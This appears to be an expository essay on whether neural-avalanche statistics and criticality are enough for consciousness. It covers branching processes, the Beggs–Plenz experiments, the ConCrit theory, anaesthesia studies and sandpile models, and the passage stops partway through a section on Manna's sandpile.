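# Whether avalanche statistics are enough for machine consciousness: the objection from simple critical systems

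## Avalanches, critical points and what counts as a sufficient condition

A system is critical when it is at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour, for example between activity that always dies away and activity that can keep itself going. Physicists developed the idea for magnets and similar materials, and neuroscientists have applied it to the brain since the 1990s. Some of them think conscious experience goes together with a brain operating at or near such a boundary. Much of their evidence is statistical. Near the boundary, activity spreads through a network in bursts of every size, many small and a few enormous, and the sizes follow a simple mathematical law.

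Very simple systems follow the same law, including computer models of sandpiles and some small chips whose circuits imitate neurons. Few people would call either conscious, so critics conclude that the statistics cannot be enough for consciousness. Whether they are right depends partly on what the statistics measure and partly on what "enough" means.

### Critical points

*Criticality in the brain* (Cocchi, Gollo and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard example of a piece of iron. Each atom is a tiny magnet that tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat flips atoms at random. In hot iron, the flips are so frequent that only small patches of atoms line up. As the iron cools, flips become rarer, and eventually the whole piece becomes a magnet. At one temperature in between, patches of every size form and dissolve, from a few atoms up to the entire piece. Temperature is the control parameter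 here, the quantity that determines which phase the system is in, and the critical point is the temperature at which the phase changes.

Only continuous phase transitions have the mixture of all sizes. Water that boils into steam jumps from one state to the other, and Cocchi's group stress that such abrupt transitions lack this mixture.

Some systems reach a critical point through their own dynamics, without anyone adjusting the control parameter. Physicists call this self-organized criticality. The classic example is a model sandpile, whose slope stays on the verge of sliding as grains drop onto it. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) states that the process needs slow driving and fast relaxation, meaning that new input must arrive much more slowly than each burst finishes.

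### Branching processes and their power laws

An avalanche is a continuous burst of activity that spreads from unit to unit. It ends when no units are active or, in systems that are always active, when total activity drops below a threshold the observer has chosen. Its size is the number of activations, and its duration is the number of time steps it lasts. If one neuron fires, then two, three, one and none in successive time steps, the avalanche has size seven and duration four.

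The simplest model of an avalanche is a branching process. Each active unit activates a random number of others in the next step, and the average of that number is the branching ratio, σ. If one unit is active at the start, then on average σ units are active in the next step, σ² in the one after, and so on. The expected avalanche size is therefore 1 + σ + σ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − σ) when σ is below 1. With σ = 0.9 the mean avalanche has 10 activations, and with σ = 0.99 it has 100. At σ = 1 the sum is infinite.

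Suppose each active unit activates two others with probability *p* and none otherwise, so that σ = 2*p*. If *p* = 0.55, then σ = 1.1, and an avalanche that starts from one unit still dies out about 82 percent of the time. In the other 18 percent it grows without limit, or in a real network until it runs out of units. Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *25 years of criticality in neuroscience*, define the critical point of such a system by this probability of never ending, which is zero up to σ = 1 and positive above it. At the critical point, where *p* = 0.5, every avalanche eventually ends, half of them with the first unit, but the mean size is infinite because the rare large avalanches are so large.

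An avalanche in which *k* tosses come up heads contains 2*k* + 1 units, since each head adds two. With a fair coin, any particular avalanche of that kind has probability (1/2)^(2*k*+1). The number of different family trees with *k* heads grows roughly as 4^*k* divided by *k*^(3/2). When the two are multiplied, the 4^*k* cancels against the coin tosses, so the probability of an avalanche with *k* heads falls off as *k*^(−3/2), a power law with exponent 3/2. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and avalanches ten times as large are about 32 times as rare, whichever size one starts from.

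*Self-organized branching processes* analyses this same two-or-none tree and derives the exponent 3/2 for size and an exponent of 2 for duration, so avalanches that last ten times as long are a hundred times as rare. These exponents do not require a coin flip. *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* (2023) gives the same two for units whose number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events, and traces the proof to 1949.

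Away from the critical point the cancellation fails. Each additional head then multiplies the probability by an extra factor of 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 1 − (1 − σ)², and large avalanches become exponentially rare beyond a certain size. This cutoff is roughly 200 units for σ = 0.9 and roughly 20,000 for σ = 0.99. *Critical Scaling and Metabolic Regulation in a Ginzburg–Landau Theory of Cognitive Dynamics* (2026) gives a general formula for avalanche sizes with the same dependence on (1 − σ)². Below the cutoff, a near-critical process produces practically the same straight line as a critical one, so an observer who can record avalanches of at most a few hundred units cannot tell σ = 0.99 from σ = 1 by looking at the line.

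The values 3/2 and 2 are the mean-field exponents, which describe an idealized system where any unit can effectively reach any other and an avalanche never returns to units it has already activated. *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011) points out that units on a lattice behave this way only above a certain number of dimensions (four for the branching process), and that in two or three dimensions the size exponent is smaller than 3/2. A system with a measured exponent of 1.3 may therefore still be critical, but in a different way.

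The size and duration of avalanches are related, and so are their exponents. The chance of an avalanche larger than *S* falls as *S*^(−1/2), and the chance of one longer than *T* falls as *T*^(−1). If larger avalanches also last longer, and typical size grows as *T*^γ, then the two chances must match, which requires γ/2 = 1. In general, γ equals the duration exponent minus one, divided by the size exponent minus one, which here is (2 − 1)/(3/2 − 1) = 2, so mean size grows as the square of duration. Nandi, Sarracino and colleagues (2022) give this argument in *On the scaling of avalanche shape and activity power spectrum* and note its one assumption, that avalanches of the same duration do not differ too much in size.

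### The original experiment

All of this was textbook mathematics when Beggs and Plenz looked for it in living tissue in *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits* (2003). They grew slices of rat cortex for about four weeks on arrays of 60 electrodes and recorded spontaneous activity in seven cultures for 70 hours in total. They divided the recordings into time bins of about 4 milliseconds and counted each unbroken run of bins with activity on at least one electrode as one avalanche.

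Avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, up to a limit near 60, the number of electrodes. The distribution of durations began with a slope close to 2, then fell off faster. One active electrode at the start of an avalanche led on average to 1.04 active electrodes in the next bin. When the experimenters shifted the recorded events at random by up to 4 milliseconds, this figure fell to 0.7, so it depended on the order of events. A drug that blocks inhibition destroyed the power law, and bursts either stayed very small or spread to all the electrodes, as in epileptic tissue. Freshly cut, chemically stimulated slices gave similar exponents over a shorter range.

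The striking match with a critical branching process set off a large literature, but it depends on the choice of bin width. Wide bins merge neighbouring avalanches and narrow bins split them, so the exponent changes with the width. Beggs and Plenz sensibly used the average interval between successive events on the array, and at that width both the exponent and the branching ratio were close to theory. The ratio was still imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.19 among cultures. For avalanches that began on several electrodes at once it was 0.90, though Beggs and Plenz expected that figure to be too low.

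### The avalanche tests

Researchers can seldom set a system's control parameter to test whether the system is critical, so they infer criticality from its avalanches. The few checks they use vary widely in how much they rule out.

The weakest condition is a power-law fit. Early studies drew a straight line through a logarithmic plot, but many curves look straight over a short range. A better method is to compare the power law with rival curves and see which makes the data more probable. Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011) did this for neuronal recordings in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, and the power law fit better than the exponential, lognormal and gamma distributions. That settles the form of the distribution in those recordings, but not its cause. Plenz and Chialvo (2009), who support the critical brain hypothesis, acknowledge this limit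 in *Scaling properties of neuronal avalanches are consistent with critical dynamics*. They write that the distributions of size and duration are insufficient to determine the process behind them, since some models without critical dynamics produce similar ones.

A branching ratio near one is more direct evidence, because the ratio, σ, is the control parameter of a branching process. But it is hard to measure, and "near" is imprecise. A living brain is never silent for long, so avalanches overlap, and where one ends and the next begins depends on the bin width, the threshold and the number of neurons recorded. Wilting and Priesemann avoid this problem by estimating the ratio from how slowly the network's activity loses its correlation with its own past, which doesn't require identifying avalanches. Applied to spikes from the cortex of living animals, their method gave values between 0.94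 and 0.998. Both are near one, but in a simple branching process the mean avalanche would be about 17 activations at the lower value and 500 at the higher. They interpret the living cortex as near-critical but subcritical, and they accept that isolated networks in a dish do reach the critical point.

Agreement among exponents is a stricter test than finding power laws alone. The experimenter fits separate power laws for avalanche size, for duration and for the growth of mean size with duration, then checks whether the third exponent has the value that the first two require. If the three power laws were unrelated accidents, their exponents would be unlikely to satisfy this equation. Quanta Magazine's *Do Brains Operate at a Tipping Point?* reports that a Brazilian team found power laws in anaesthetized rats across many levels of synchrony among neurons, but the three exponents agreed only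 at one moderate level. Beggs called the result a "smoking gun". Sipling and colleagues dispute what it proves, arguing that the equation holds for any system without a characteristic scale, critical or not.

Systems that do have a critical point can also satisfy the equation when they are away from that point. Nandi and colleagues simulated networks of 16,000 neurons. They tuned one without inhibitory neurons to its critical point, then moved it away from that point by making a growing share of the neurons inhibitory. The relation between the exponents held until more than a fifth of the neurons were inhibitory.

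Shape collapse is the most demanding of the common checks. Researchers take all avalanches that last 10 steps and average their activity at each step, which gives a hump. Avalanches that last 40 steps give a hump four times as long. At a mean-field critical point, where size grows as the square of duration (γ = 2), it should also be four times as tall. They then divide each hump's length by the duration and its height by the duration raised to the power γ − 1, which is just the duration when γ = 2. If the system has no characteristic scale, all the humps fall onto one curve. In the critical networks of Nandi and colleagues, that curve is close to a parabola. It need not be symmetrical, and in recordings from zebrafish larvae it leans to the left.

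A collapse is unlikely to happen by chance, because a whole curve has to agree, whereas the other tests compare only a few numbers. In *Crackling noise*, Sethna, Dahmen and Myers, who made the method widely known, call power laws "probably accidental" when the corresponding shapes fail to collapse. The method has been useful in their own field. Three rival models of the crackle that magnets give off all matched the measured exponents reasonably well, but none reproduced the lopsided shape of the average avalanche in one experiment.

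A further check, which the others leave out, is how the cutoff in avalanche size changes with the size of the system. In a critical system, only the system's size limits the largest avalanches, so the cutoff should keep rising as the system grows, whereas in a near-critical system it eventually stops. Nandi and colleagues treat continued growth of the cutoff as the mark of a power law that is due to criticality. It is easy to add neurons in a simulation, but Beggs and Plenz were working with tissue and could only discard electrodes from the analysis. The cutoff fell with the number of electrodes, which showed that the array had limited the avalanche sizes they could observe, but not how far the power law would have continued in a larger piece of cortex.

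A system can also be critical and fail avalanche tests. *Inhibition causes ceaseless dynamics in networks of excitable nodes* (2013) describes a small experiment on a branching process that was critical by construction. The paper defines an avalanche as any stretch during which activity stayed above a threshold, as one must with a brain whose activity never stops. The sizes kept their exponent of 3/2, but the durations no longer followed a power law. Passing avalanche tests is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being critical, and researchers observe only the test results.

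Cortex and very simple machinery can pass the same tests because, close to a critical point, the details of the parts stop mattering for behaviour at large scales. Systems built from quite different parts end up with the same exponents and avalanche shapes, which physicists call universality. Sethna and colleagues rely on it when they model iron as a cubic grid of arrows that point up or down, because a different grid would have given the same large-scale behaviour. Universality allows a toy model to explain a real material, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer consciousness from the exponents, since whatever distinguishes a cortex from a grid of arrows is among the details that do not affect them.

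### Necessary, sufficient, or a marker

The claim that criticality and consciousness are linked can mean at least three things, and evidence that would refute one may not count against another. We can illustrate the differences with lit windows at night as a sign that someone is home.

Light is neither necessary nor sufficient for someone to be home, because a family may be asleep in the dark and a timer may switch on the lights in an empty house. Light can still be an excellent marker of occupancy. Suppose a street has 100 houses, with people at home in 60 of them. The lights are on in 54 of those 60 houses, and timers have switched them on in 4 of the 40 empty ones. Then 93 percent of the lit houses (54 of 58) have someone in them, compared with 14 percent of the dark ones (6 of 42). These figures apply only to that street. In a seaside resort in winter, where every house has a timer and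 hardly any has an occupant, a lit window is not evidence that someone is home.

Applied to consciousness, the necessity claim is that nothing is conscious unless it is critical. Wilting and Priesemann's estimates count against the strict form of this claim, since some of their animals were awake while their cortex ran slightly below the critical point. A defender will want to say "near-critical" instead, but would then need to specify how near.

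The sufficiency claim is that every critical system is conscious. It applies to all systems, including sandpiles and chips, so data from brains alone could not establish it, while a single unconscious critical system would refute it. A property that is not sufficient on its own may still be part of a combination that is.

The marker claim is more modest and applies only to a specified population. For example, it might be that among adult human patients, some awake and some under anaesthesia, those whose brains are closer to criticality are more likely to be conscious. A sandpile is not a counterexample, because it is outside that population. But this also means we can't use the claim to judge a sandpile, a chip or anything else outside the population in which someone has checked it.

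Each of the three claims has two versions, one about criticality and one about passing avalanche tests, and the difference matters a great deal for sufficiency. An unconscious system that passed every test without being critical would refute the claim that passing the tests is enough for consciousness, but a defender could still hold that criticality is enough. That defence does not work against a system whose criticality is known from its design. For example, a computer program that repeatedly tosses the fair coin described above has a branching ratio of exactly one because its programmer wrote it that way. Anyone who holds that criticality alone is enough must say either that this program is conscious or that a branching process is the wrong kind of critical system.

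## The case for linking consciousness to criticality

Gerhard Werner made an early and ambitious version of the proposal in *Consciousness Viewed in the Framework of Brain Phase Space Dynamics* (2011). He treated consciousness as a collective product of the brain's neural dynamics, just as the magnetism of a piece of iron is a collective product of its atoms.

Werner thought physicists already had the right tools for describing such large-scale properties. One is the renormalization group, a procedure that repeatedly replaces small blocks of units with single averaged units and tracks which features of the system survive. At a critical point, the system looks statistically the same after every round. He presumed that subjective experience is our way of knowing a level of reality that arises from phase transitions in the brain, body and environment together. By itself, this is a philosophical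 position, and an experimenter would need something more specific to measure.

### ConCrit

*The concrit framework* (2026), by Inbal Algom and Oren Shriki of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, links consciousness to criticality on the grounds that a network approaching a critical point develops richer internal representations and becomes more sensitive to its own state. Algom and Shriki infer that a system capable of experience is more likely to be conscious near criticality and more likely to lose consciousness as it moves away.

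In *From structure to experience*, Algom, Nachshoni and colleagues (2026) explain why each property should matter for experience. They draw on Spinoza's view that mind and body are one thing under two descriptions, so they do not look for a mechanism that turns brain activity into experience. On their view, near-critical activity is conscious experience, described physically.

Richness here means the Shannon entropy of the patterns a brain can produce. It increases when the brain has more distinguishable patterns or uses them more evenly. A network that produces four patterns equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, and one with 1,024 equally frequent patterns has 10 bits. Far below the critical point, almost every burst of activity dies out immediately, so the patterns are few and small. Far above it, bursts tend to spread through the whole network and look alike. Near the critical point,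 bursts of every size occur, and the repertoire of patterns is larger.

Algom and colleagues argue that this repertoire limits the range of experiences a brain can support. They count only structured patterns, which is necessary because pure noise has the highest entropy. But Shannon entropy does not distinguish structure from noise, so they still need a measure of structure.

They call the other property internal susceptibility, meaning a system's sensitivity to its own earlier states. It grows near the critical point for the same reason that the mean avalanche size in a branching process grows as σ approaches 1. A small internal fluctuation vanishes almost immediately well below the critical point, but near that point it influences the network for a long time.

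Algom and colleagues connect this with access consciousness, a philosophical term for mental contents available for reasoning, verbal report and the control of action. A brain can reflect on a state only if that state affects what the brain does next, and feedback loops between regions make this possible. That seems right as an account of what reflection requires, but it doesn't follow that susceptibility amounts to reflection. A coin-tossing program with σ = 0.99 has high susceptibility, but its only state is the number of active units.

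ConCrit is appealing largely because it might unify better-known theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when it sets off an "ignition", a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity that makes the information available across the brain. In a network near a critical point, a small input can set off a large coordinated response, so ignition should be more likely there. The fit is imperfect because a critical network also produces many medium-sized responses, while ignition is supposed to have a threshold.

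Integrated information theory starts from the structure of experience and ties consciousness to a system's power to affect itself as a whole, called intrinsic cause–effect power. Algom and colleagues take richness to correspond to this power. The correspondence is loose, because entropy depends on which patterns occur, while cause–effect power depends on what causes them. Others have also pursued the connection, including the neuroscientist Enzo Tagliazucchi in a 2017 network model.

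### The weak and the strong version

Algom and colleagues describe a weak and a strong version of ConCrit. In the weak version, proximity to criticality increases the likelihood or intensity of conscious experience. This treats proximity to criticality as a marker of consciousness, and studying people under anaesthesia is a fair test of it. In the strong version, criticality is "both necessary and sufficient for consciousness". They specify that whenever a system's conscious state changes significantly, its distance from criticality must also change measurably.

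The explanation is weaker than the claim it explains. If it is true, a brain cannot be conscious at one time and unconscious at another if it is equally far from criticality at both. This is a demanding hypothesis that experiments could refute. But it only concerns differences within a single system, whereas criticality would be sufficient for consciousness only if every critical system were conscious.

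ConCrit's predictions require only that consciousness and criticality vary together. Algom and colleagues restrict these predictions to biological systems whose consciousness we can assess independently. By analogy, if on some hospital ward any change in the severity of a patient's infection came with a change in body temperature, temperature would be an excellent guide to each patient's condition, but a bath at 39 °C would still not have an infection.

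They also write that criticality may not be the only route to conscious experience. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that criticality is "necessary", unless they offer that claim as a hypothesis to test rather than a view they hold.

### Avalanches under three anaesthetics

Anaesthesia is an obvious way to test the link, but people who have stopped responding may still be conscious. Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024) used this distinction in *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness*. They analysed electroencephalograms (EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) of 15 healthy adults before and during general anaesthesia with propofol, xenon or ketamine, with five people per drug. All 15 stopped responding, but the ketamine group later reported vivid, dream-like experiences, while the other two groups reported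 no experiences. If criticality goes with consciousness and not with responsiveness, ketamine should leave it roughly intact.

This study did measure avalanches, meaning runs of events close together in time. An event was any point at which the signal was more than two standard deviations from its mean. Under propofol and xenon, avalanches became rarer, especially large ones. The branching ratio fell, and the exponents for size and duration moved further from the relation that a critical system should satisfy. Ketamine changed none of these measures significantly, though it made long avalanches rarer, and its curves lay between those for waking and those for the other two drugs.

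A power law with a cutoff described avalanche sizes in all 15 recordings under anaesthesia but in only 10 of the 15 from waking, so its presence alone did not distinguish the conscious brains. In the unconscious brains, the curve had an earlier cutoff and a steeper slope. When the researchers compared the power law with rival curves, it also fitted avalanche sizes less well under propofol and xenon than during waking, while ketamine made no significant difference. The study therefore supports distance from criticality as a marker of consciousness.

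With only five people per drug, a significance test could easily miss a moderate effect of ketamine, and the whole separation of consciousness from responsiveness depends on the ketamine result. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* provides some independent support from macaques, in which propofol dramatically restricted the size and duration of avalanches, while ketamine left the dynamics closer to those of waking. All the states, including propofol anaesthesia, kept some signs of criticality.

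Maschke and colleagues also tried to predict the perturbational complexity index, one of the most sensitive measures of consciousness in people who cannot respond. Researchers obtain it by stimulating the cortex with a magnetic pulse and calculating how hard the resulting EEG pattern is to compress. A response that fades quickly or looks the same everywhere compresses well and scores low. A network near a critical point should score high, because the pulse's effect neither dies out at once nor overwhelms the whole network. Woodrow Shew and colleagues had already found something similar in cortical cultures, which few people would call conscious. The cultures' responses to stimulation were most varied when excitation and inhibition were in balance, which was also when their avalanches were scale-free.

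To make the prediction, the researchers trained a statistical model on the resting EEG of 14 people, applied it to the fifteenth, and repeated this for each person. The predictions were off by 0.065 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.35 separated every conscious recording from every unconscious one, for both the measured and the predicted values.

This is impressive for about five minutes of resting EEG, but the model combined avalanche measures with measures of chaos, complexity and spectral shape, so we can't tell how well it would have done with avalanche measures alone. Much of the accuracy may also come from the two groups being well separated and therefore easy to tell apart.

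*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) approached the same question with a simulated brain. In the simulation, a similar regime of activity produced both complex responses to stimulation and fluid, varied activity at rest. The study's recordings from people awake and under anaesthesia also suggest that spontaneous activity can be enough to assess consciousness. These results make the link between resting dynamics and the index more plausible, though they do not single out avalanches either.

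### The edge of chaos

Researchers can also look for a critical point without using avalanches. In *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, Toker, Pappas and colleagues (2022) object that power laws occur at many kinds of phase transition, so avalanches cannot show which transition the waking brain is near. They tested for the edge of chaos, the boundary between stable systems and chaotic ones, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. They applied the 0–1 chaos test, which scores a signal from 0 (periodic) to 1 (chaotic), to slow oscillations, with cutoffs between 1 and 6 cycles per second.

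They began with a mathematical model of the cortex, where they could calculate chaos directly and check the test against it. In the model, waking activity was just on the chaotic side of the boundary between stability and chaos. Activity under anaesthesia was much more chaotic, while seizure activity was stable, and both produced less varied signals than waking activity.

Recordings from real brains matched this pattern. The waking data came from five people with epilepsy and two macaques, the anaesthesia data from three people and two macaques, and the seizure data from three people.

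The model also predicted that if LSD brings the brain closer to the edge of chaos from the chaotic side, it should make cortical activity both less chaotic and more varied. Magnetic recordings from 16 people who took LSD or a placebo showed both effects. The reduction in chaos was larger in those who rated the experience as more intense, with a correlation of 0.55. The LSD result is the best evidence in the study because the prediction was counterintuitive and could easily have failed.

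The index that Toker and colleagues propose for clinical use is less convincing. It converts the chaos score into a measure of closeness to the edge, so they had to choose the chaos score at which the index peaks. They tried 19 values, and only 0.85 gave a significant difference between conscious and unconscious states after correction for multiple tests. They see this as further evidence that waking activity is weakly chaotic. But it also means that they chose the peak to suit the waking brains in their data, so the index should be high during waking. With that value, the index rose in all four patients with traumatic brain injury as they regained consciousness, but these patients were among the 12 subjects whose data Toker and colleagues used to choose the value.

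Maschke and colleagues also found more chaos under propofol and xenon, and again no change under ketamine. Their unconscious participants were therefore subcritical in their avalanche dynamics, because activity died out too soon, but also further into chaos than when awake. These results are compatible because the two critical points are distinct. Saying that "the brain is near criticality" is therefore incomplete without specifying which critical point.

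### Slow signals under propofol

In *Large-scale signatures of unconsciousness are consistent with a departure from critical dynamics*, Tagliazucchi, Chialvo and colleagues (2015) relied on critical slowing down rather than on measurements of avalanches or chaos. Critical slowing down is the tendency of disturbances to fade more slowly near a critical point. In a branching process, the expected activity after a disturbance takes about 7 steps to halve when σ = 0.9 and about 69 when σ = 0.99. If a brain moves away from criticality, its activity should therefore depend on its own past for a shorter time.

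The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned twenty volunteers who were awake, sedated with propofol, unconscious and then recovering, and excluded eight who had moved their heads too much. They measured the signal's memory with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a signal without long-range correlations in time and between 0.5 and 1 for one with them.

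In the remaining 12 people, the average exponent in grey matter was lower during unconsciousness than during waking. The regions with significant changes included the thalamus and much of the frontal cortex. A container of water in the same scanner had an exponent of around 0.5, so the higher values in the brain did not come from the machine. Light sedation produced no significant drop in any region, which suggests that the drop accompanies loss of consciousness and not just the presence of propofol in the blood. But the unconscious participants were also more heavily drugged, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing consciousness from the effect of a higher dose.

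The same group expected a brain near criticality to explore more of the activity patterns its wiring allows. In keeping with this, correlations between regions matched the anatomical connections less well during unconsciousness. The mismatch was greatest in people whose signals had lost the most memory. A simple simulated network with a critical point reproduced these findings and the unconscious brain's weaker response to stimulation.

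A more direct approach is to look for the phase transition itself. If the waking brain is close to one, raising the dose of propofol should push the brain across it. *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* took this approach and reports the association stated in its title. The drug's concentration acts somewhat like a control parameter, which most human studies lack. But the outcome was unresponsiveness, which doesn't establish unconsciousness, since the people who dreamed under ketamine were also unresponsive.

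### How well the findings agree

Measures of avalanches, chaos and long-range correlations all suggest that propofol moves the brain away from a critical point, but the detailed findings agree less well. Tagliazucchi and colleagues found weaker long-range correlations in time under propofol, whereas Maschke and colleagues found stronger ones in EEG rhythms between 1 and 4 cycles per second. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* describes a similar conflict between an EEG study that found an increase under anaesthesia and an earlier study that found a decrease.

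Both results could be right, since the fMRI signal fluctuates over tens of seconds and the EEG rhythms cycle in less than a second. But then a theory that predicts shorter memory in unconscious brains has to specify the time scale in advance.

Measures of richness raise the same kind of problem. Maschke and colleagues found that Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how hard a signal is to compress, fell under propofol and xenon, as expected under ConCrit. But multiscale entropy, another measure of variety, unexpectedly rose. They suggest that some measures of randomness keep increasing beyond the critical point. That would explain the rise, but it would also mean that those measures can't be used as evidence of closeness to criticality.

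Methods vary just as much in the wider literature. Walter and Hinterberger (2022), in *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness*, found 71 publications from 1998 to 2021, of which only 16 reported human data. Ten studies used EEG or MEG, with six kinds of measure among them, and only two of the ten analysed avalanches. Most of the human evidence for the link therefore rests on measures other than avalanche statistics, and a sandpile with the right avalanches does not automatically reproduce that evidence.

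*A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework* (Gervais, Boucher and colleagues, 2023) is broader and includes 49 studies of altered states of consciousness. Thirty-three involved only humans, 15 only animals and one both. Eighteen studied anaesthesia, 13 sleep and 12 epilepsy. For every kind of altered state, at least some studies reported a departure from criticality, but most could not determine its direction.

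Limited, preliminary evidence suggests that deep sleep is subcritical, that seizures are supercritical and that psychedelics bring the brain closer to the critical point than ordinary waking does. The psychedelics finding fits the LSD result well. The seizure finding seems to contradict Toker and colleagues, who place seizures on the stable side of the edge of chaos. This conflict may only reflect the use of different critical points, because a seizure can spread through the whole brain and still be highly repetitive.

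Clinical researchers have started to treat criticality as one marker of consciousness among several. In *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*, Ping, Guan and colleagues (2025) include it among six classes of EEG measure and evaluate a range of markers on four datasets. One hard task is to distinguish patients who show intermittent signs of awareness from those who open their eyes but show none. The measures they single out as particularly good at this include the slope of the power spectrum and the connectivity between frontal and parietal cortex, but no avalanche statistics.

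In a 2025 paper in *Neuron*, the biologist Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew, the physicist behind the culture experiments, propose criticality as a unifying theory of brain function and disease. Hengen says in *A unified theory of the mind*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, that brains need criticality "to think, remember and learn".

If he is right, there is a good reason for healthy brains to stay near a critical point, which makes the link with consciousness less mysterious. But his view also suggests a rival explanation of the anaesthesia results. A drug that pushes the brain away from criticality would disrupt thinking, memory and learning together. Consciousness might depend on one of these, or on something else that fails at the same time, rather than on criticality itself.

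## Sandpiles, spiking chips and trained networks that show avalanches

The anaesthesia studies compare brains with other brains, so they cannot show whether the same statistics also occur without consciousness. Testing that requires systems that few people would call conscious. One is the sandpile model, which the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published in 1987, long before Beggs and Plenz recorded from slices of cortex. *Inhomogeneous sandpile model* credits the three with introducing self-organized criticality as a feature that many different systems share.

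### The sandpile rule

The Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld (BTW) model is a square grid with a whole number of grains on each site. A program drops a grain on a random site. Any site with four or more grains topples, losing four grains and passing one to each of its four neighbours. This may bring a neighbour up to four grains, so that it topples too. The program drops the next grain only when every site has three or fewer. Sites on the edge have fewer than four neighbours, so when they topple, the surplus grains fall off the grid.

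An avalanche is all the topplings that follow one added grain. Its size is the number of topplings. If all overloaded sites topple together in each round, its duration is the number of rounds.

A 3 × 3 grid is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose every site has three grains, 27 in total, and the next grain lands in the centre.

| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Topplings | Grains lost |
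|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain added | 3 3 3 | 3 4 3 | 3 3 3 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 3 4 3 | 4 0 4 | 3 4 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 5 0 5 | 0 4 0 | 5 0 5 | 4 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 1 3 1 | 3 0 3 | 1 3 1 | 5 | 8 |

The avalanche has a size of 10 and a duration of 3. Twelve of the 28 grains fall over the edge and 16 are left. The centre topples twice, which cannot happen to a unit in a simple branching process.

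The next grain has a much smaller effect. If it lands in the middle of one of the four sides, that site topples once, and if it lands anywhere else, nothing topples. The rule hasn't changed, so the difference between ten topplings and none comes entirely from the arrangement of grains that earlier avalanches left.

### How the pile becomes critical

An ordinary phase transition underlies this behaviour. It can be seen in models where grains neither enter nor leave the grid, like those that *Absorbing-state phase transitions in fixed-energy sandpiles* examines. The average number of grains per site is then a control parameter. Toppling soon stops for good if this average is low, but continues indefinitely if it is high enough.

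The original sandpile approaches this boundary without anyone setting the number of grains. While the grid is fairly empty, avalanches are small and few grains reach the edge, so the pile fills up. Once it is very full, avalanches cross the whole grid and carry many grains over the edge. The pile settles at the level where, on average, one grain leaves for each grain added.

Slow driving matters because avalanches would merge if grains arrived while others were still moving, and a fast enough stream would keep the pile in constant motion. Letting grains leave only at the edge forces avalanches to be large. In the long run, each site must lose as many grains as it gains. This condition leads to the same equations as a random walk that ends when the walker steps off the grid, and the mean number of topplings per added grain is a quarter of the walker's average number of steps. That mean is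 0.82 on a 3 × 3 grid, roughly 370 on a 100 × 100 grid and roughly 35,000 on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, and it grows without limit as the grid gets larger. It would level off if grains could also vanish from the interior at some fixed rate.

The same figures give a lower bound on the branching ratio. Every toppling in an avalanche except the first is caused by an earlier one, so an avalanche of *S* topplings contains *S* − 1 caused topplings. With a mean of 370 topplings per avalanche, the branching ratio is at least 1 − 1/370, or about 0.997.

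The term "self-organized" is therefore accurate but easy to misread. Nobody adjusts the number of grains, but the modeller chooses to add them extremely slowly and to let them leave only at the edge. Without those two choices, the pile would not be critical.

### Exponents in two dimensions

The exponents of the two-dimensional sandpile differ from the mean-field values of 3/2 for avalanche size and 2 for duration. *Universality in sandpiles* reports a size exponent of 1.27 and finds that the cutoff in avalanche size grows as the grid width to the power 2.7, so a grid ten times as wide allows avalanches about 500 times as large.

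We can check these two exponents against the walker. The mean of a power law with exponent 1.27 grows as the cutoff to the power 2 − 1.27 = 0.73. If the cutoff grows as the width to the power 2.7, the mean should grow as the width to the power 2.7 × 0.73 = 1.97. This agrees very well with the walker, whose number of steps grows as the square of the width.

*Numerical Determination of the Avalanche Exponents of the Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld Model* proposes that many sandpile models share a duration exponent of 3/2, because an avalanche spreads much like a random walk. This is easy to confuse with the mean-field exponent for size, which is also 3/2, when comparing sandpiles with brains. A two-dimensional sandpile has exponents of about 1.27 for size and 1.5 for duration, so it does not reproduce the values near 1.5 and 2 that Beggs and Plenz found in cultures.

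It is unclear whether the BTW model follows simple scaling laws in two dimensions. Under ordinary finite-size scaling, the curves of avalanche sizes for different grid sizes have the same shape and collapse onto one another when rescaled. *Universality in sandpiles* reports a collapse of this kind. But *Inhomogeneous sandpile model* describes earlier work that found multifractal scaling, in which small and large avalanches scale with different exponents, so no single rescaling fits both. Lübeck, in *Moment analysis of the probability distributions of different sandpile models*, also disputes the simpler picture and notes that the exact avalanche exponents of the two-dimensional model are unknown. If multifractal scaling is correct, the usual equation connecting the exponents doesn't apply to the model, as *Absorbing-state phase transitions in fixed-energy sandpiles* points out. The most famous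 example of self-organized criticality may therefore fail one of the stricter avalanche tests.

### A better sandpile for the objection

S. S. Manna proposed a variant in which a site can hold at most one grain at rest. When a second arrives, the site topples and sends its grains to randomly chosen neighbours, as *Universality in Sandpile Models* describes. This random choice seems to make the scaling simpler. The earlier work that found multifractal scaling in the BTW model found ordinary finite-size scaling in Manna's.

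Manna's model has exponents of 1.275 for size and 1.493 for duration in the comparison of avalanche exponents. For these to agree, mean size must grow as duration to the power 0.493/0.275, or about 1.79, instead of the mean-field value of 2.

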